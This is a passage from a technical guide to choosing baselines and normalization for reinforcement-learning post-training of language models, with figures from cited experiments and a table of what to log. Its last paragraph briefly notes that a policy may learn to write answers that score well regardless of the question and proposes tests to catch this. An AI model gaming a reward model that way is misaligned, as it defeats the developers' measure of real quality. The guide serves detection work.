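Here R₀ is the starting rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half its total gain, and B sets the steepness. Suppose two recipes start at 0.20 with B = 1.5. The first has a ceiling of 0.55 and a C_mid of 2,000 GPU-hours, while the second has a ceiling of 0.61 and a C_mid of 3,000. The first is ahead after 1,000 GPU-hours, 0.29 to 0.27, but the second is ahead after 16,000, 0.58 to 0.54. The researchers saw this kind of reversal when they varied the batch size. Runs with larger batches learned more slowly at first but ended higher.

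*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compares a reward for passing all of a program's tests with a reward equal to the share of tests passed. Under GRPO, the graded reward sped up early learning, perhaps because dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards amplified partial successes while full ones were rare. The speedup was smaller under RLOO, which does not do this division. The early gain did not last with either method, and under RLOO the two rewards ended at 41.0 and 40.8 per cent.

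A fair comparison also needs a separately tuned learning rate for each variant, because removing a divisor changes the size of the updates. Rankings from small evaluation sets can also be unreliable. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes results on 36 samples whose ranking changed when the test set grew to 500.

### Right-or-wrong rewards on deterministic tasks

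A reasonable starting point is a baseline computed from a group of 8 to 16 responses per prompt, no division by the group's standard deviation, and a constant divisor for the token losses. Updates then follow the gradient of the plain success rate, so a developer knows what the run is optimizing. The developer can tune the group size later, because *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* found almost the same learning curves for 8, 16, 24 and 32 responses per prompt when the total number of responses was fixed.

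The main argument against this setup is that the developer may not want to maximize the plain success rate. If solving hard problems matters most, dividing by the group's mean reward gives them extra weight without also favouring easy ones. Bay and Yearick likewise treat the divisor as a choice of objective rather than a correction.

Extra weight on hard prompts makes a faulty checker more harmful. If the checker marks 10 per cent of wrong answers as right, a group of eight wrong answers contains at least one false success 57 per cent of the time. Dividing by the group's mean or standard deviation then gives that wrong answer a large positive advantage.

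Hou tested a checker that rejected 10 per cent of right answers and accepted 10 per cent of wrong ones. Two training runs with different seeds still achieved 91 and 106 per cent of the normal gain. Such errors multiply the expected reward gap between right and wrong answers by 0.8 and add a constant, which the baseline removes. Dividing by the standard deviation does not exactly cancel the factor of 0.8, although Hou argues that it does. At a success rate of 0.1, the errors raise the standard deviation from 0.30 to 0.38, whereas exact cancellation would require it to fall to 0.24, so the division does not fully protect hard prompts from a noisy checker.

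### Learned reward models

With a learned reward model, it is safer to subtract the group's mean and divide by one batch-wide standard deviation. The subtraction removes the prompt offset exactly, and the shared divisor keeps advantages small when rewards within a group are nearly tied. Wei and colleagues avoided dividing by the group's standard deviation in their control tasks because, with continuous rewards, it can differ between groups by orders of magnitude.

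The drawback is that prompts with widely spread scores dominate the update. Training can also fail to improve a small but reliable part of the reward, as happened with the format reward in the *GDPO* experiments of Liu and colleagues, although the correctness reward still rose. A developer who combines several rewards should therefore plot each one separately and consider normalizing them separately if one stays flat.

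### Outcomes that depend on chance

If the model forecasts uncertain events and the reward depends on what happened, the code should not divide by the group's standard deviation, because that pushes forecasts away from the true probabilities. It is safe to subtract the group's mean and to use a divisor shared by a large batch.

This matters less if users only need to know which outcome is more likely. Leaving out the division also causes a problem when the reward is the logarithm of the forecast probability. A forecast of 0.01 for an event that happens scores −4.6, and a few such cases can dominate a batch. The Brier score avoids this because its penalty cannot exceed 1.

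### Only one response per prompt

A group baseline isn't available when the training code can't repeat a prompt, for example because a real user or a changing website supplied it. If prompts come back later in training, a stored reward estimate for each one can serve as the baseline with almost no extra compute. If they don't, a critic can predict the reward of a new prompt, and with λ = 1 its errors add noise but no bias.

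The alternative that takes the least compute is the version of *REINFORCE++* (2025) with one response per prompt, which subtracts the mean of the whole batch and divides by its standard deviation. It suits prompts with similar average rewards and needs a large batch. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, warns that statistics from small minibatches are noisy.

Before ruling out sampling a group of responses per prompt, a developer should check whether the generation budget allows it. A budget of 256 responses can cover 256 prompts once or 64 prompts four times. The second option gives every prompt its own baseline without generating more responses, but each update includes fewer prompts.

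### Long tasks with many turns

For long tasks, the choice between a critic and a group baseline should depend on how many trajectories the run can generate per update. With a few hundred, a critic with λ close to 1 is worth testing. In the terminal experiments, PPO with 128 trajectories per update matched GRPO with 512, at an estimated 91 GPU-hours compared with 342. With 2,048 trajectories, GRPO matched PPO while using 18 to 29 per cent less compute, so GRPO, the simpler method, is preferable at that size. These figures come from one seed. The critics also saw the grading tests, so a critic without them may help less.

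*Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards* (2026) rejects group comparisons for a different reason. When several agents work in sequence, the later ones see different inputs in each attempt, so the paper calls comparisons within a group ill-defined and normalizes across the whole batch instead. But the average reward of other attempts at the same task is still a valid baseline. It doesn't account for differences in the later agents' inputs, but neither does the batch mean, which also doesn't account for the task's difficulty.

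### What to log during training

The validation score has to come from the true checker, even if training uses a simpler reward. Hou at first reused the training reward for validation in runs that rewarded only the answer's format, so the "accuracy" logged for all 80 steps was actually the format rate, near 1.0. The table lists other measurements that can reveal problems with the baseline, the divisors or the reward.

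| Measurement | Warning sign | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reward variance between prompts | High, with a batch mean as the baseline | Switch to a baseline for each prompt |
| Silent groups | Many all-wrong groups | Answer extraction, format, difficulty |
| Silent groups | Many all-right groups | Replace solved prompts |
| Update weight by success rate | Ratios differ from the formula | Divisor and grouping in the code |
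| Length of right and wrong answers | Only wrong answers grow | Divisor for token losses |
| Calibration | Forecasts move towards 0 and 1 | Division by the group's standard deviation |
| Reward-model score with another prompt | The ranking barely changes | Whether the score depends on the question |

To estimate the share of variance between prompts, the code should compute the reward variance within each group, using G − 1 as the divisor, and average these variances to get W. The variance of the group means minus W/G estimates the variance between prompts. In the batch of three prompts, W is 0.194 and the group means have a variance of 0.146. The corrected between-prompt variance is 0.097, or 33 per cent of the total, compared with 43 per cent without the correction. Three prompts are too few for a reliable estimate, so a real run should use hundreds. With a group baseline, the advantages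 in every group must add up to zero. If they don't, the code has probably averaged over the wrong responses.

Estimating the share of silent groups requires each prompt's own success rate, because applying the formula to the average rate gives too low a figure. Hou's model solved 18.3 per cent of problems before training. At that average rate, the formula predicts that 20 per cent of groups of eight will be silent, but the actual share at the start was 28 per cent with one seed and 56 per cent with the other. All-wrong groups are the first to investigate. When the reward stays at zero, Verma advises checking the spread of rewards, the answer extractor and the format reward. In Hou's case the problem was the prompt. Without three worked examples, the model solved only 0.08 per cent of problems, and 99.4 per cent of groups would have been silent.

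With rewards of 1 and 0, a group's update weight is half its average absolute advantage. In groups of eight, a group with one right answer should have 66 per cent of the weight of an evenly split group if advantages are divided by the standard deviation, and 44 per cent if they are not, so this ratio is a quick way to check whether the configuration setting took effect. For graded rewards, the log should also show each group's standard deviation. If it is no larger than the change in score from rewording a response without changing its meaning, the ranking in that group is mostly noise.

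Response lengths are easiest to interpret on a fixed set of prompts, because otherwise the average length of correct responses rises whenever the model starts solving harder problems. The log should also show what share of responses hit the length limit. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, the original recipe became unstable once more than 10 per cent of responses hit it.

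Measuring calibration requires a large set of events with known outcomes. With 500 events in ten equal bins, the observed frequency in a bin near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.06, so a smaller gap between forecast and observed frequency may just be noise. The share of forecasts below 0.05 or above 0.95 gives an earlier warning. If that share keeps rising while accuracy stays flat, the forecasts are probably becoming overconfident.

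Prompt offsets make it hard to interpret how a reward model's raw score changes when the prompt is swapped or removed. A better test scores two responses under the same prompt, one written for it and one good response written for another prompt. The first should score higher almost every time, and a rate near 50 per cent means the score doesn't depend on the question. A second test removes the prompt and checks whether the ranking within each group changes. An unchanged ranking is less worrying than a rate near 50 per cent in the first test. Both tests need repeating with fresh responses during training, because the policy may learn to write answers that score well whatever the question.
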